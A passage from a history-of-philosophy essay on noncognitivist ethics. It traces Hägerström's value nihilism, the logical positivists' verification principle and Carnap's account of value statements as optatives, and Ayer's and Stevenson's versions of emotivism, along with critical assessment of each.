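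Hägerström next opposed the Austrian philosophers Alexius Meinong and Christian von Ehrenfels, who explained value through feeling and desire. They distinguished the emotional experience of valuing a thing from the value judgment, which they took to be a theoretical judgment that such an experience occurs, a view close to subjectivism. In a 1907 review, Hägerström had already objected to equating value with the valuer's pleasure, since a patient who finds his medicine disgusting does not feel obliged to refuse it. In a 1910 essay he attacked the Austrian distinction itself. He argued that if I judge that a thing pleases me, I have only established another fact, this time about myself. As *A Call for Scientific Purity* explains, he held that a fact acquires value for me only when I take a stand for or against it. Feeling must therefore be part of the value judgment, and not merely what the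 judgment is about.

### The indifferent observer

Hägerström's inaugural lecture as professor, given on 18 March 1911, shocked some of the audience. He published it a month later as *Om moraliska föreställningars sanning* ("On the Truth of Moral Propositions"; Hägerström, 1911). It set out what historians often call the first developed noncognitive theory of morals. The philosopher Anton Marty had proposed something similar in 1908, but less prominently and less sharply.

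The lecture opens with a story from Herodotus about Greeks who would not eat their dead fathers and members of an Indian tribe who were horrified at the thought of burning theirs. Hägerström asks whether there is any standard for deciding who is right. Hans Larsson, the professor of philosophy at Lund, replied in 1915 that both peoples acted out of piety towards their fathers, so they may have shared a principle (Petersson 2003, *Hans Larsson och värdenihilismen*). Larsson was right that the story does not prove a basic conflict of values, but even if everyone agreed, Hägerström could still ask how they knew that they were right.

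Hägerström then suggests that the search for a standard may be misconceived. Gold is not the sort of thing that can be just or unjust, and perhaps a moral idea is not the sort of thing that can be true or false. His main argument starts from Kant's remark that duty presents itself to us only when we are acting or about to act. Hägerström infers that we must take an interest in whatever we see as our duty. If we observe ourselves with no interest except in the investigation, we find a feeling of duty and an impulse to act, but these are only psychological events, and we don't find among them that we ought to do the thing. If we examine the action instead, we may find that it would make everyone happy, or even that a god has commanded it, but neither would show that the action is worth doing. He says that for an indifferent spectator it is meaningless that one thing should be better than another,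 but that "ought" regains a definite meaning as soon as we have to choose and feel the pull of different motives.

From this Hägerström concludes that when we think an action right, we are not thinking that rightness really belongs to it. He argues that to think something is really so is to think it is so whatever we feel about it, but value has no meaning apart from what someone feels.

Danielsson (1990), in *Hägerströms huvudargument*, shows how hard it is to turn this passage into a good argument. Petersson, in a book of 1973, had reconstructed it in three steps:

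1. Nobody can value a thing without having a certain feeling.
2. Nobody needs a feeling in order to make a judgment.
3. Therefore to value a thing is not to make a judgment.

The steps are valid, but Danielsson cannot find the premise about judgment in the lecture. Hägerström says that the facts we judge to exist do not depend on our feelings, but it doesn't follow that the act of judging never depends on them. Value judgments might be a special kind of judgment that always comes with a feeling. Hägerström also can't assume without argument that people who value a thing take its value to depend on their own attitude. A woman who condemns cruelty will usually say it would still be wrong if she came to enjoy it.

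Danielsson proposes a more original reading, in which the indifferent spectator tries and fails to imagine an action as a duty. The spectator can imagine wanting to do it, or imagine that it brings happiness, but neither is the same as its being a duty. The argument is then that every judgment has a content we can imagine whatever our attitude, and that a valuation is not a judgment because it has no such content. Danielsson thinks the claim about judgments is easier to reject than the claim about valuations, and he seems right. Someone who has never cared about anybody may be unable to imagine grief, but it is still true or false that a certain widow is grieving.

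In a course of lectures in the autumn of 1911, Hägerström imagined a visitor from another planet who lacks our emotions and collects information about human emotional behaviour. The visitor could find out, for example, that people shout at thieves and weep at funerals, but Hägerström said this information would mean nothing in moral terms. In a manuscript from the previous year, he had distinguished two meanings of "this is valuable": that Peter or Paul values it, and that it has real value. The visitor could establish a great deal about what Peter and Paul value without establishing anything about real value.

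There may have been no wrongness to find, but the emotionless visitor's failure to find it doesn't prove this. A deaf visitor would miss the music at a concert even though the orchestra was playing. Hägerström could reply that the deaf visitor can use instruments to detect sound as vibrations in the air, whereas no instrument detects wrongness. But no instrument detects numbers either, and Moore had compared goodness to numbers. A visitor without emotions could still do arithmetic, and a rationalist such as Samuel Clarke would expect it to use the same kind of reasoning to work out that killing the innocent is wrong. Hägerström assumes that it could not, which is the point on which he and the rationalists disagree.

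The example does support a narrower claim, that the visitor could learn that human beings condemn cruelty, and why, without condemning it. To conclude that there are no values for the visitor to miss, Hägerström also needs his theory of what exists. According to Wedberg, he believed he could prove that nothing exists outside space and time. In the lecture, as translated in *A Call for Scientific Purity*, he says, "Existence and value signify something entirely different". Moore would have agreed with that sentence, since he denied that goodness exists, but he did not infer that nothing is good.

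### Primary and secondary valuations

Hägerström's 1911 theory holds that a person who says lying is bad expresses a connection in her mind between the idea of lying and an emotion, not a genuine judgment. Her sentence looks like a statement of fact because the connection is so stable. Parents and teachers establish it in childhood, and public opinion maintains it.

In 1912 Hägerström restricted this account to what he called primary valuations, in which a person responds emotionally to the thing itself. He now also recognised secondary valuations, which state that the thing has a special property, its value. Suppose a man sees someone beating a dog and is revolted. His revulsion is a primary valuation and is neither true nor false. If he calmly tells a friend the next day that the beating was wrong, meaning that it had a certain quality he noticed at the time, he is making a secondary valuation.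 Hägerström held that all secondary valuations are false. In his view, the beating had no such quality, and the man has projected his feeling onto it. In 1917 Hägerström distinguished several kinds of secondary valuation and argued that all of them are false.

Hägerström had thus added an error theory to his emotivism, decades before the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie made error theory well known. This removes one difficulty with the lecture. Hägerström can now accept that the woman who says cruelty would still be wrong if she enjoyed it is making a claim about a property of cruelty, as she seems to be, and say that she is mistaken. The change also helps with an objection suggested by Larsson's remark that moral opinions can contradict one another, which is puzzling if they are not judgments. Secondary valuations are judgments, so they can contradict one another. But Petersson finds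 that Hägerström wavered over whether valuations stand in logical relations and never settled the question.

Wedberg points out a difficulty with the notion of projection. If I see a painting as pleasing in just the way that I see it as square or dark, it is hard to explain why the darkness belongs to the painting and the pleasingness only to me. Hägerström tried several explanations. One was that we do not experience feelings as located in space, and he thought that everything real is in space. This explanation fits badly with the claim that we see the pleasingness in the painting.

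### "Value nihilism"

Hägerström's theory is best known in Sweden as "value nihilism". Petersson records that the critic John Landquist coined the name in the 1930s, and it encouraged people to think that Hägerström believed nothing matters. In July 1940, a year after his death, a Gothenburg newspaper printed an article titled "Hägerström and Hitler", which blamed philosophies like his for preparing the way for the worship of power.

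Someone who says that nothing matters is normally adopting an attitude of indifference and inviting others to share it. On Hägerström's theory, that is a valuation like any other, and it does not follow from the theory any more than "kindness matters" does. The same is true of the claim that all moral views are equally good. Petersson notes that Hägerström distinguished this claim from his own view that there is no standard outside our valuations by which to measure them. After 1912 he could state as a plain truth that nothing has the property of value. But accepting this gives no one a reason to stop caring about anything, because it is just another fact, and on Hägerström's view a fact has no value for us until we take a stand on it.

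Hägerström also had strong moral convictions. Mautner lists humanity, a forgiving disposition and moral independence among them. Hägerström disliked the ideas of guilt and retribution, and wanted society to consider calmly what it must do to protect itself from criminals. He thought a will governed by duty was a kind of slave. Wedberg adds that he hoped his theory would make morality more tolerant and less vindictive. That was a prediction about the theory's effects, which he could make without claiming that tolerance follows from it.

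Hägerström was less consistent about the role of the moral philosopher. He ended his 1911 lecture by saying that moral science can only teach about morals and cannot teach morals, yet Mautner finds that he told his students that obedience to duty is impure and that some ideas of virtue harm society. An emotivist can express such opinions, but a philosopher who has promised to keep value judgments out of his science must make clear that he is no longer doing science when he expresses them.

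Hägerström thought that facts were relevant to values. He observed that people who learn more about human suffering usually become more humane in their judgments. Knowledge changes feelings in such cases, but it does not prove that the new feelings are correct, and it works only on people who already have suitable feelings. He compared trying to convince Cesare Borgia that a more sociable character is objectively right to a sheep proving to the wolf that it is wrong to bite so carelessly.

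Few philosophers outside Scandinavia knew of this. Hägerström wrote in difficult Swedish and German, and Broad says that English and American philosophers developed similar theories between the wars without any knowledge of his. A. J. Ayer, who made emotivism famous in 1936, was one of them.

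## Reichenbach, Carnap and logical positivism, 1913 to 1963

To show that an observer without feelings misses no values, Hägerström needed a theory of what exists. The logical positivists thought a theory of meaning would be enough. They were philosophers and scientists who gathered in the 1920s around Moritz Schlick in Vienna and Hans Reichenbach in Berlin. Their best-known argument against moral knowledge, which A. J. Ayer later took to England, runs like this:

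1. A statement has cognitive meaning only if it is logical, so that the meanings of its words settle whether it is true, or if experience could count for or against it.
2. A pure value statement, such as "killing is evil", is not logical, because someone who denies it does not contradict himself.
3. No experience could count for or against a pure value statement.
4. Therefore pure value statements have no cognitive meaning and are neither true nor false.

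The requirement about experience in the first premise is the verification principle. The argument covers only "pure" value statements, which call something good in itself, because many others can be tested. If a doctor says that it is good to boil the water, meaning that boiling prevents cholera, experience can prove her wrong. Uebel (2025), in *Sociopolitical Engagement and Scientific Value Freedom*, explains that the Vienna Circle treated all such conditional statements, which call something good as a means to an aim, as ordinary empirical claims.

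The positivists argued that if no experience bears on whether an act has Moore's non-natural property of goodness, then neither the claim that the act has it nor the claim that the act lacks it has cognitive meaning. They therefore did not have to prove that the property doesn't exist. Rudolf Carnap, the member of the Vienna Circle who wrote most carefully about values, later called his position "simply a special case" of the thesis that all knowledge is either empirical or logical. Clarke and Moore would have rejected this thesis because they believed in a third kind of knowledge.

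### A principle that fails its own test

The verification principle does not look like a truth of logic, and no experiment could confirm it, so it seems to have no cognitive meaning by its own standard. Carnap replied that the principle is a proposal about what language to use for science, not a discovery about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* explains that he thought it a mistake to argue over whether a proposal is true. People can discuss only its usefulness and consequences.

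This reply removes the contradiction, but it weakens the argument, because a follower of Moore who declines the proposal makes no factual mistake. Carnap could point out that disputes about testable claims often end, while metaphysical disputes have gone on for centuries. But anyone who believes in moral knowledge will think a language seriously defective if such knowledge can't be expressed in it. Carnap can use the principle to invite Moore to speak a language in which nobody claims to have moral knowledge, but not to show that he is wrong.

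The philosopher Alexander George objects that, on Carnap's view, the choice between such languages is not subject to reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with an earlier reading by Howard Stein. In that reading, the later Carnap describes a continuous adjustment in which our knowledge informs our values and our values guide our choice of language. This describes sensibly how scientists work, but Moore could make the same adjustments and still keep his own language.

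The principle was also hard to state. An early version required that a statement be completely verifiable by experience. This would exclude the laws of science, since nobody can check that every piece of copper expands when heated. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap admitted that the old requirement had excluded some scientific sentences along with the metaphysical ones, and he set out to modify it. In 1956 he proposed another version, meant to admit terms like "electron", which name things nobody observes directly. David Kaplan published counterexamples to it three years later. Others have since suggested repairs, but Carnap never found a version precise enough to apply.

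These difficulties matter to ethics. If physicists may speak of electrons because electrons help explain what we observe, a moral realist could argue that we may speak of injustice because it helps explain why slaves revolted. Carnap could answer that suffering and resentment explain the revolts equally well. He may be right, but the dispute would then be about which explanation is best, and the verification principle would not settle it.

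### Schlick's factual ethics

Schlick accepted the verification principle but thought value statements could meet it. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930) he held that to call a thing valuable is to say that it, or the thought of it, produces pleasure or pain in some feeling being. This is a psychological claim, and experience can count for or against it. He thought that a society calls conduct morally good when it believes the conduct promotes the society's welfare. He took the central question of ethics to be why people behave morally, which made ethics a branch of psychology.

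Schlick answered the many philosophers who would say that ethics should justify norms, not explain behaviour, by arguing that we can justify a norm only by deriving it from a higher one. Someone might derive "do not lie" from "do not destroy trust", and that from something more general, but the derivation has to stop. On his view, we can say only that people accept the highest norm, which is a statement of fact.

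Schlick's theory is a form of subjectivism, so a positivist did not have to be an emotivist. Carnap could accept most of Schlick's psychology and still deny that it covers everything people mean by "good". A woman might condemn duelling in a society that admires it, while agreeing that her neighbours approve of duels, enjoy them and believe that they keep up the nation's courage. Schlick could suggest that she expects duelling to do more harm than her neighbours realise, but she may condemn it without expecting this. Carnap can say more simply that she is against duelling and her neighbours are for it.

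### From student politics to disguised commands

Reichenbach rejected moral knowledge years before the Vienna Circle had a theory of meaning. In 1913, as a student, he wrote an essay on the aims of the Free Students, a movement of German students who belonged to no fraternity. One of its leaders, Felix Behrend, had claimed that these students shared an objective interest. Reichenbach answered that to have an interest is to take a position, so an interest that thousands of people share is still subjective. He wrote that evaluation has "nothing to do at all with logic" and that nobody can expect to refute another person's values by reasoning.

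Reichenbach nevertheless recommended an ideal, that people should choose their own values and demand the same freedom for everyone. The only immorality he recognised was an inconsistency between a person's goal and his actions, so anyone who forces a man to do what he thinks wrong forces him to be immoral. This ideal has content, although Reichenbach called it "purely formal". A man who sincerely wants everyone to obey the Church acts consistently if he persecutes unbelievers. In the essay, Reichenbach tells him both to pursue his own goal and to leave others free to pursue theirs, but does not say which to do when he cannot do both.

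The First World War seems to have weakened this tolerance of disagreement. In 1918 Reichenbach took it for granted that there is "one superior system" of values, and Carnap wrote to friends of their shared belief in the "objective validity" of political value judgments. Carnap probably meant that nations must agree on some values if they are to avoid another war, which does not require values to be facts. Reichenbach's remark is isolated and harder to interpret.

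Carnap set out his mature view in a 1929 lecture at the Bauhaus in Dessau. Damböck (2024) shows in *Carnap's Scientific Humanism* that the lecture closely followed the sociologist Max Weber, whom Carnap had read the year before. Carnap argued that we can use science to learn how to reach a goal, what side effects to expect and whether our goals are compatible, but not to choose the goal. He called rational thinking a signpost in life rather than a leader. He also warned that people who notice a conflict among their values often distort their view of the facts to hide it. For instance, a smoker who wants a long life may persuade himself that tobacco is harmless.

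In *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935) Carnap put this view in linguistic terms, calling a value statement "a command in a misleading grammatical form". "Do not kill" is a command, and nobody asks whether it is true. He held that "killing is evil" expresses the same wish, but that its grammar had misled most philosophers into trying to prove or refute it.

This account is too narrow. We say that Nero was wrong to kill his mother, but we cannot command him to do anything. Someone who calls a sunset beautiful isn't telling anybody what to do either.

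The philosopher Huw Price raises a different difficulty in *From Non-cognitivism to Global Expressivism*. People reply "that's true" to moral claims all the time, and Price notes that Carnap either missed the question of why they do so or did not care about it. Carnap also came to hold a thin theory of truth, on which calling a statement true does little more than repeat it. Anyone willing to say "killing is evil" may then add "and that's true", and Carnap has no deeper notion of truth with which to correct her. Price thinks noncognitivists should stop denying that value statements are true and rely on their positive claim about what people use these statements to do. That is good advice, though it gives up the conclusion of the positivist argument as Carnap stated it.

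### Reichenbach's democratic principle

Reichenbach returned to ethics in *The Rise of Scientific Philosophy* (1951), which he wrote in the United States. He now held that moral statements express volitions, or acts of will. Some volitions are personal. If I decide to learn the piano, I don't insist that you learn it too. Others are "moral directives", such as "nobody should steal", which I regard as necessary for the group and demand that everyone follow. Reichenbach added that people mostly acquire these directives from the society they grow up in.

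This gave him an answer to the claim that everyone may do as he likes if there is no moral knowledge. "Everybody has the right to do what he wants" is an imperative too, and noncognitivism gives it no special standing. Reichenbach opposed it with the democratic principle that all people are entitled to set up their own moral imperatives and to demand that everyone follow them. He expected the resulting conflicts, such as those over divorce laws or control of the atom bomb, to lead to "mutual adjustment" between individuals and the group.

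The 1951 principle improves on the 1913 ideal because it allows people to make demands on one another. But it does not settle whose demand should prevail, and "entitled" is a moral word. Reichenbach accepted that the principle expressed his own will. He could defend it to readers who had grown up, as he put it, "imbued with the essence of democracy", but he had no argument that a dictator would have to accept.

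### Taking a value statement apart

Carnap gave his fullest account of values in a reply to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, which he wrote in the mid-1950s and published in 1963. He began by conceding that much of what people say about values is cognitive. Statements about what people approve of are factual, and so are statements about the means to an end. Other statements are analytic, meaning that they are true because of what their words mean. The part that is not cognitive is an optative, a sentence that expresses a wish. Carnap used the term broadly, to cover requests, commands, proposals, decisions, approvals and preferences as well. This broad use solves the problem about Nero, since we can disapprove of a murder that nobody can now prevent.

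Suppose a woman says that the death penalty is bad and gives several reasons when someone asks her to explain. Carnap's method is to sort those reasons.

| What she may mean | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It deters murder no better than long prison sentences do | Factual | Studies of murder rates |
| Courts sometimes condemn innocent people | Factual | A review of old cases |
| Most of her fellow citizens oppose it | Factual | A survey |
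| If all killing by the state is bad, then the death penalty is bad | Analytic | The meanings of the words |
| Would that no state put anyone to death! | Pure optative | Neither evidence nor logic |

The first line of the table is not a value judgment by itself, because it counts against the death penalty only for someone who wants fewer murders or wants no one to die for nothing. To find out which optative lies behind her statement, we can ask whether she would still be opposed if courts never made mistakes and every execution prevented ten murders. If not, her underlying wish may be that as few people as possible die by violence; otherwise, it may be the wish in the last line. Two opponents of the death penalty can use the same sentence for years without noticing that their underlying wishes differ.

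Carnap thought that moral and political discussions are more fruitful when people separate the factual questions from the rest, so that they can offer evidence on the factual questions and keep persuasion, appeals and education for the others. This benefit does not depend on noncognitivism. Moore could sort the woman's reasons in the same way and say that the last line of the table should read "putting people to death is bad in itself", which he would regard as true or false.

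The method therefore illustrates Carnap's view but does not prove it. His "thesis of noncognitivism" holds that if we interpret a value statement as neither factual nor analytic, it is neither true nor false. This follows almost by definition from his assumption that there is no third kind of knowledge. He also asserted that there are pure optatives, which anyone can accept, since "please close the door" is probably one. The disputed claim is that a moral judgment contains nothing more than facts, logic and a wish, and Carnap based this claim on his general view of knowledge.

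### Two perfect reasoners

Carnap held that two people could share all their beliefs, reason perfectly by the standards of deduction and induction, and still differ in their values. He claimed only that this is logically possible, so evidence that people agree, or are coming to agree, would not refute him. According to *Carnap's Noncognitivism*, he even sympathised with a friend's hope that humanity would gradually come to share one system of values.

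In a manuscript of 1958, which he first intended for the reply to Kaplan and then withdrew, Carnap described decisions in a way that makes the possibility easy to see. A rational person has a credence function *c*, which gives the probability of each possible course of the world on the evidence, and a value function *V*, which gives the worth of each to her. Her preference for an action is the sum

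Pr(*a*) = Σ *V*(*w*) × *c*(*w*, *e* and *a*)

taken over every possible course of the world *w*, where *e* is her evidence and *a* the action. She should choose the action with the highest total.

Two legislators must decide whether to keep the death penalty. Both think that if they keep it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the state will execute only guilty people and a 10 per cent chance that it will also execute someone innocent. Both value no executions at 0 and executing only the guilty at 10. The first values the execution of an innocent person at −50, so for her keeping the penalty has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, and she votes to keep it. The second values it at −200, so he gets 9 − 20 = −11 and votes for abolition. They have the same evidence, and neither makes a mistake in arithmetic.

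Carnap held that a rational value function should take account of everything the person values, follow from general principles and change smoothly. But he recognised that these conditions would permit values that nearly everyone would consider "completely wrong and immoral".

The example shows that the thesis is consistent with decision theory. It does not show that values are not facts, because the theory puts probabilities and values into separate functions from the start. Carnap's opponents can respond in several ways:

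- Moore could say that the legislators share only their beliefs about natural facts, and that at least one of them has a false belief about how bad it is to execute the innocent.
- Kant would say that they have not yet reasoned perfectly, because deduction and induction leave out practical reason.
- A cognitivist who rejects internalism can accept Carnap's thesis as it stands. She thinks that two people could both know that an execution is wrong and that only one of them might care.

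The last response is the most damaging, because it allows that the two people may share even moral beliefs. To get from the thesis to noncognitivism, Carnap must also show that the attitude in which they differ is the moral judgment itself. Hume's followers thought it was, because moral judgments seem to move us. Ordinary speech gives Carnap some support, since we would naturally say that the legislators disagree about how bad it is to execute an innocent person, but Moore can explain this equally well.

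### Satisfaction in the long run

Kaplan had called Carnap an emotivist, but admitted that the term was too narrow for a group that included both Reichenbach, who explained value statements in terms of volitions, and Carnap, who explained them in terms of commands. Carnap accepted that he belonged in this group but preferred the name "non-cognitivism", which he was among the first to use. He thought critics had come to associate "emotivism" with the idea that a value statement expresses only a passing emotion, whereas he believed it expresses "satisfaction in the long run".

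A man may read about a murder and shout that the killer should hang, but no longer want this a week later, after calming down and thinking about what an execution involves. Carnap would not treat the shout as his considered value judgment. Damböck connects this requirement of reflection with the German youth movement, to which Carnap and Reichenbach had both belonged, and its insistence on living by one's own sincere convictions. On this view, a person should distrust moods and propaganda and find out what she still wants after considering the evidence and the consequences.

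"Abolition will satisfy me in the long run" is a prediction that may turn out to be false. If that is what the woman means when she calls the death penalty bad, she is stating a fact about herself, which would make Carnap a subjectivist rather than a noncognitivist. To avoid this, he has to say that she expresses a lasting attitude without predicting that it will last. If she changes her mind after twenty years, she was wrong about herself, but her earlier opposition was neither true nor false. This position is consistent, but it means that people can be mistaken about their own values, which brings Carnap closer to ordinary moral talk than the comparison with commands did.

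### Freyer and the charge of irrationalism

In April 1938 Carnap, who had emigrated to the United States, heard the American philosopher Joseph Leighton give a presidential address. Leighton argued that, since the Nazis had superior force, a logical positivist "would be not rational if he complained" when they sent him to a concentration camp or beheaded him. Damböck reports that Carnap noted the remark in his diary and slept badly.

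Leighton's conclusion does not follow. The prisoner's complaint expresses his opposition to what the Nazis are doing, and a person can rationally oppose his own murder without a proof. "Submit to the strongest" is also a value judgment, so on Carnap's view force cannot prove it.

The sociologist Hans Freyer is a harder case, because he did combine noncognitivism with fascism. He and Carnap had known each other in Jena before the First World War, and they discussed philosophy in the early 1920s. Freyer agreed with Carnap that a person finds values only within himself. But in *Der Staat* (1926) he gave a leader, or *Führer*, the task of creating values for a whole people. Where citizens' feelings conflict with the leader's values, the leader is to win them over by what Freyer called a "noble fraud". The citizens must then freely affirm the state, with all its hardships and even the parts they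 cannot understand.

Noncognitivism alone did not lead Freyer to this. In a 1930 essay he also held that a closed system of values is "predefined" for each people at its place on the earth, which sounds more like a belief in objective values than a denial of them. Damböck answers the charge against noncognitivism by arguing that it does not commit anyone to a particular politics. Anarchists, fascists and democrats have all held it, and each had to add political values of their own.

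Carnap also demanded that people examine the consequences of their aims, and adopt an aim only if they are willing to accept those consequences. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* argues that this demand makes his version of noncognitivism political, because it condemns any government that depends on hiding facts from its citizens. Carnap raised the same concern in a 1936 talk at Harvard, where he called illogical thought a disease that logicians can diagnose but only psychologists and social scientists might cure.

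The demand protects citizens who follow it, since people who check the facts are harder to deceive. It does much less to restrain the leader, who can study the consequences of his fraud carefully, find that it will produce an obedient people and a war, and want both. His choice may then get the highest total in Carnap's formula. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* takes the hopeful view that real fascists go wrong through irrational thinking and seldom through knowingly adopting catastrophic values, but it offers little evidence for this psychological claim.

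A cognitivist can say that such a leader is mistaken about what is good. Uebel replies that cognitivists cannot establish the truth of their unconditional value statements either, and that repeating a claim forcefully does not justify it. Carnap could not prove the leader wrong, but he never thought this obliged him to be neutral. In 1934 he wrote that when people cannot settle a question by theory, they can still try to influence one another's decisions by "exhortation, education, example".

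## Ayer and Stevenson, 1923 to 1963

Emotivism first appeared in English as a few short remarks. In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), a general book about language, C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards distinguished using words to refer to things from using them to express or arouse feelings. They suggested that "good", as Moore used it, refers to nothing, and that adding "is good" to "this" shows the speaker's attitude and perhaps encourages others to share it. In 1933 W. H. F. Barnes proposed, in a two-page note, that value judgments began as exclamations of approval. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Religion and Science* (1935) that "this is good in itself" expresses a wish that everybody should desire the thing, which Carnap later called an optative.

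Two young philosophers developed these remarks into theories. A. J. Ayer was 25 when he published *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1936, and the American Charles Stevenson followed with a paper a year later. Stevenson named a passage in Ogden and Richards's book as the source of his ideas, and David Wiggins reports in *Ayer's Ethical Theory* that Ayer later conjectured that they had influenced him too.

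### Ayer's argument by elimination

Ayer took up ethics to protect his theory of knowledge. As a positivist, he accepted the verification principle, and value statements looked like an exception because they seem to tell us something that no experience can test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* quotes his later explanation that he was concerned with "maintaining the general consistency of my position".

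In chapter 6 Ayer sorts the contents of books on ethics into four classes. Definitions of moral words belong to philosophy, and descriptions of moral experience belong to psychology or sociology. Exhortations to be good belong to none of these fields. The fourth class is moral judgments, such as "stealing is wrong". These would be ordinary factual statements if moral words had factual definitions, so he examines the main proposed definitions.

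Ayer rejects the subjectivist definition of a right action as one that people in general approve of, or that the speaker approves of. A woman can say that most people approve of something wrong, or even that she sometimes approves of what is bad, without contradicting herself. He rejects the utilitarian definition of a right action as the one that would produce the greatest happiness on the same grounds, since a man can think without contradiction that it would be wrong to frame an innocent person even if this made everybody happier. Ayer does not object to giving "right" a new, utilitarian sense, but he denies that it has this sense now. He also allows that people sometimes use "wrong" to state a plain fact, as when an anthropologist uses it to record what a tribe condemns.

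If moral words have no factual definitions, we might still know moral truths by intuition, as Moore thought. Ayer objects that what seems certain to one person often seems doubtful or false to another. People can settle a disagreement about a liquid's boiling point by heating some of it, but they have no such test for conflicting moral intuitions. A moralist may insist that he "knows" he is right, but his opponent may "know" the opposite, so he is telling us only about his own state of mind.

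Ayer concludes that moral words stand for nothing. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". Adding "wrongly" is like saying the sentence in a tone of horror. Someone who says that stealing money is wrong in general states nothing, and might as well write "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks that by convention show disapproval. Moral words also arouse feelings and prompt people to act. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to an order, "you ought to" is gentler, and "it is good to" is hardly more than a suggestion.

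Like later emotivists, Ayer separates emotivism from subjectivism by distinguishing between expressing a feeling and stating that one has it. He points out that we can express boredom by our tone and gestures while talking about something else.

Moore had objected that if subjectivism were true, people could not disagree about moral questions, such as whether thrift is a virtue or a vice. Ayer thought the objection applied equally to his own theory, because two expressions of feeling cannot contradict each other. He accepted the consequence and denied that people ever dispute about values.

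Ayer says that disputes that seem to be about values are about facts. We argue that our opponent has mistaken somebody's motive, misjudged the effects of an action, or overlooked special circumstances. We hope that he will feel as we do once he sees the facts, and he usually does, because he has usually had the same moral education. If he accepts every fact and still disagrees, we give up arguing, tell him that his moral sense is undeveloped, and "finally resort to mere abuse". Ayer challenges doubters to invent an argument about values that does not turn out to be about logic or fact.

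### Ayer without the verification principle

Ayer's case against the definitions does not use the verification principle, so rejecting that principle does not refute it. His case resembles Moore's open-question argument and has the same weaknesses.

Ayer's objection to intuition still holds in part. Conflicting intuitions give us a reason to doubt that anyone has moral knowledge, but they don't show that there is nothing to know. Nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, yet either he did or he didn't. Ayer could answer that somebody might have been there to hear the sneeze, whereas no possible observation would reveal wrongness. That difference is real, but it is a reason to deny that "stealing is wrong" is true or false only if we accept the verification principle.

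Ayer's claim that "wrong" adds nothing factual loses the most support without the verification principle. He reached it by ruling out every kind of fact the word might state, and only the principle ruled out Moore's non-natural facts. He could have argued from motivation, as many later noncognitivists did, but Mahon (2005), in *Emotivism and Internalism*, finds that Ayer refused to endorse internalism and never used such an argument.

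Ayer's account may still be the best description of what people do with moral words. Brand Blanshard, in *Emotivism*, a chapter of his *Reason and Goodness* (1961), sets out the evidence fairly before attacking the theory. Condemnation comes in every degree from mild distaste to fury. People change one another's moral views all the time by working on their emotions, but nobody would try to change a chemist's view of the composition of sugar that way. However well a judge sums up, he is unlikely to convince a mother that her son deserves the gallows. As Blanshard says, these observations show only that feeling influences moral judgment, not that moral judgment is feeling. Feeling can influence beliefs about facts too, since the same mother may refuse to believe that her son fired the shot.

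The claim about disputes does not depend on the principle. It describes how people argue, and much of it is true. But arguments in geometry also stop when they reach the axioms, and nobody infers that the axioms express emotion. Ayer had little to say about the case that matters most to his theory, in which two people accept all the same facts and remain opposed. They may stop arguing, but they still disagree, and Ayer had no account of what they disagree about.

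### Stevenson's three requirements

Stevenson (1908–1979) gave such an account. He had studied philosophy at Cambridge and then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, worked closely at Harvard with Ralph Barton Perry, who explained value in terms of "interest", meaning any attitude for or against something. Stevenson wanted to know what people are doing when they call things good, and he was not defending a larger philosophical system.

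In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson says that any account of the central sense of "good" must meet three requirements:

1. People must be able to disagree sensibly about whether a thing is good.
2. Goodness must have a kind of "magnetism". Anyone who recognises that a thing is good must thereby become more inclined to favour it.
3. Scientific method alone must not be enough to establish that a thing is good.

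Stevenson tests these requirements on definitions that he attributes, with some simplification, to Hobbes and Hume. "Desired by me" fails the first requirement, for the reason Moore gave. "Approved by most people" fails the second, because someone could learn from an opinion poll that a thing is good and feel no more drawn to it than before. Both definitions fail the third, because we could prove the first kind of judgment by introspection and the second by a vote.

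A more careful philosopher might define the good as whatever most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. Stevenson replies that this still decides what is good by majority vote, though among well-informed voters, and that it has "dressed up democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". An aristocrat who thinks little of the majority's taste could refuse to accept the vote as proof without misusing the word "good".

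Opponents could reject the requirements themselves. The second is a form of internalism, and the third is close to Moore's open question. Stevenson regarded all three as common sense, and they do describe what many people expect of the word "good". But an error theorist could agree and add that nothing meets all three.

Stevenson believed an account based on interests could meet them, provided moral judgments do more than report existing interests. Someone who tells a man that he ought not to steal is trying to make him disapprove of stealing. Stevenson compared the difference between older theories and his own to that between describing a desert and irrigating it.

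### Emotive meaning

To explain how a word can have such an influence, Stevenson distinguishes two purposes for speaking. People use words descriptively to convey beliefs, and dynamically to vent feelings, create a mood or get somebody to act. A man who tells a visiting neighbour that he is loaded down with work may be giving him news, asking for sympathy or hinting that the neighbour should leave.

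These purposes vary too much between occasions to be the meaning of the words. Stevenson therefore identifies a word's meaning with its lasting tendency to produce, and to result from, certain psychological states in people who speak the language. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and "good" likewise keeps its tendency to express and encourage favour even while a proofreader is checking its spelling. Emotive meaning is the part of this tendency that concerns feelings and attitudes. A word acquires it through the history of its use, which is why it would be hard to express merriment by saying "alas".

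Two expressions can describe a person identically but differ in emotive meaning. Stevenson imagines a man who calls a 59-year-old Miss Jones an "old maid" in front of other people. He intends no insult, but she takes offence, and she would have minded less if he had said "elderly spinster".

This theory answers Blanshard's objection that, for an emotivist, no two people can mean the same thing by "good", because the meaning is an emotion and each person has his own. If emotive meaning is a tendency of the word in the language, two people can use the word with the same meaning and feel quite differently, just as they can both say "alas" over different losses.

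A causal tendency still seems too broad to count as meaning. The word "cancer" frightens most people who hear it, but a pathologist who writes it on a form is not expressing fear. Stevenson said that a full definition would need further restrictions. In *A Defence of Emotivism*, Allan (2015) supports most of Stevenson's theory but is unsure about this part. Allan also reports that Stevenson later accepted a correction from the philosopher J. O. Urmson. Stevenson had written that moral words "evoke" attitudes, but he came to say that a speaker "invites-so-to-speak" the hearer to share her attitude. This is an improvement, because the invitation can fail without changing what the speaker's words mean.

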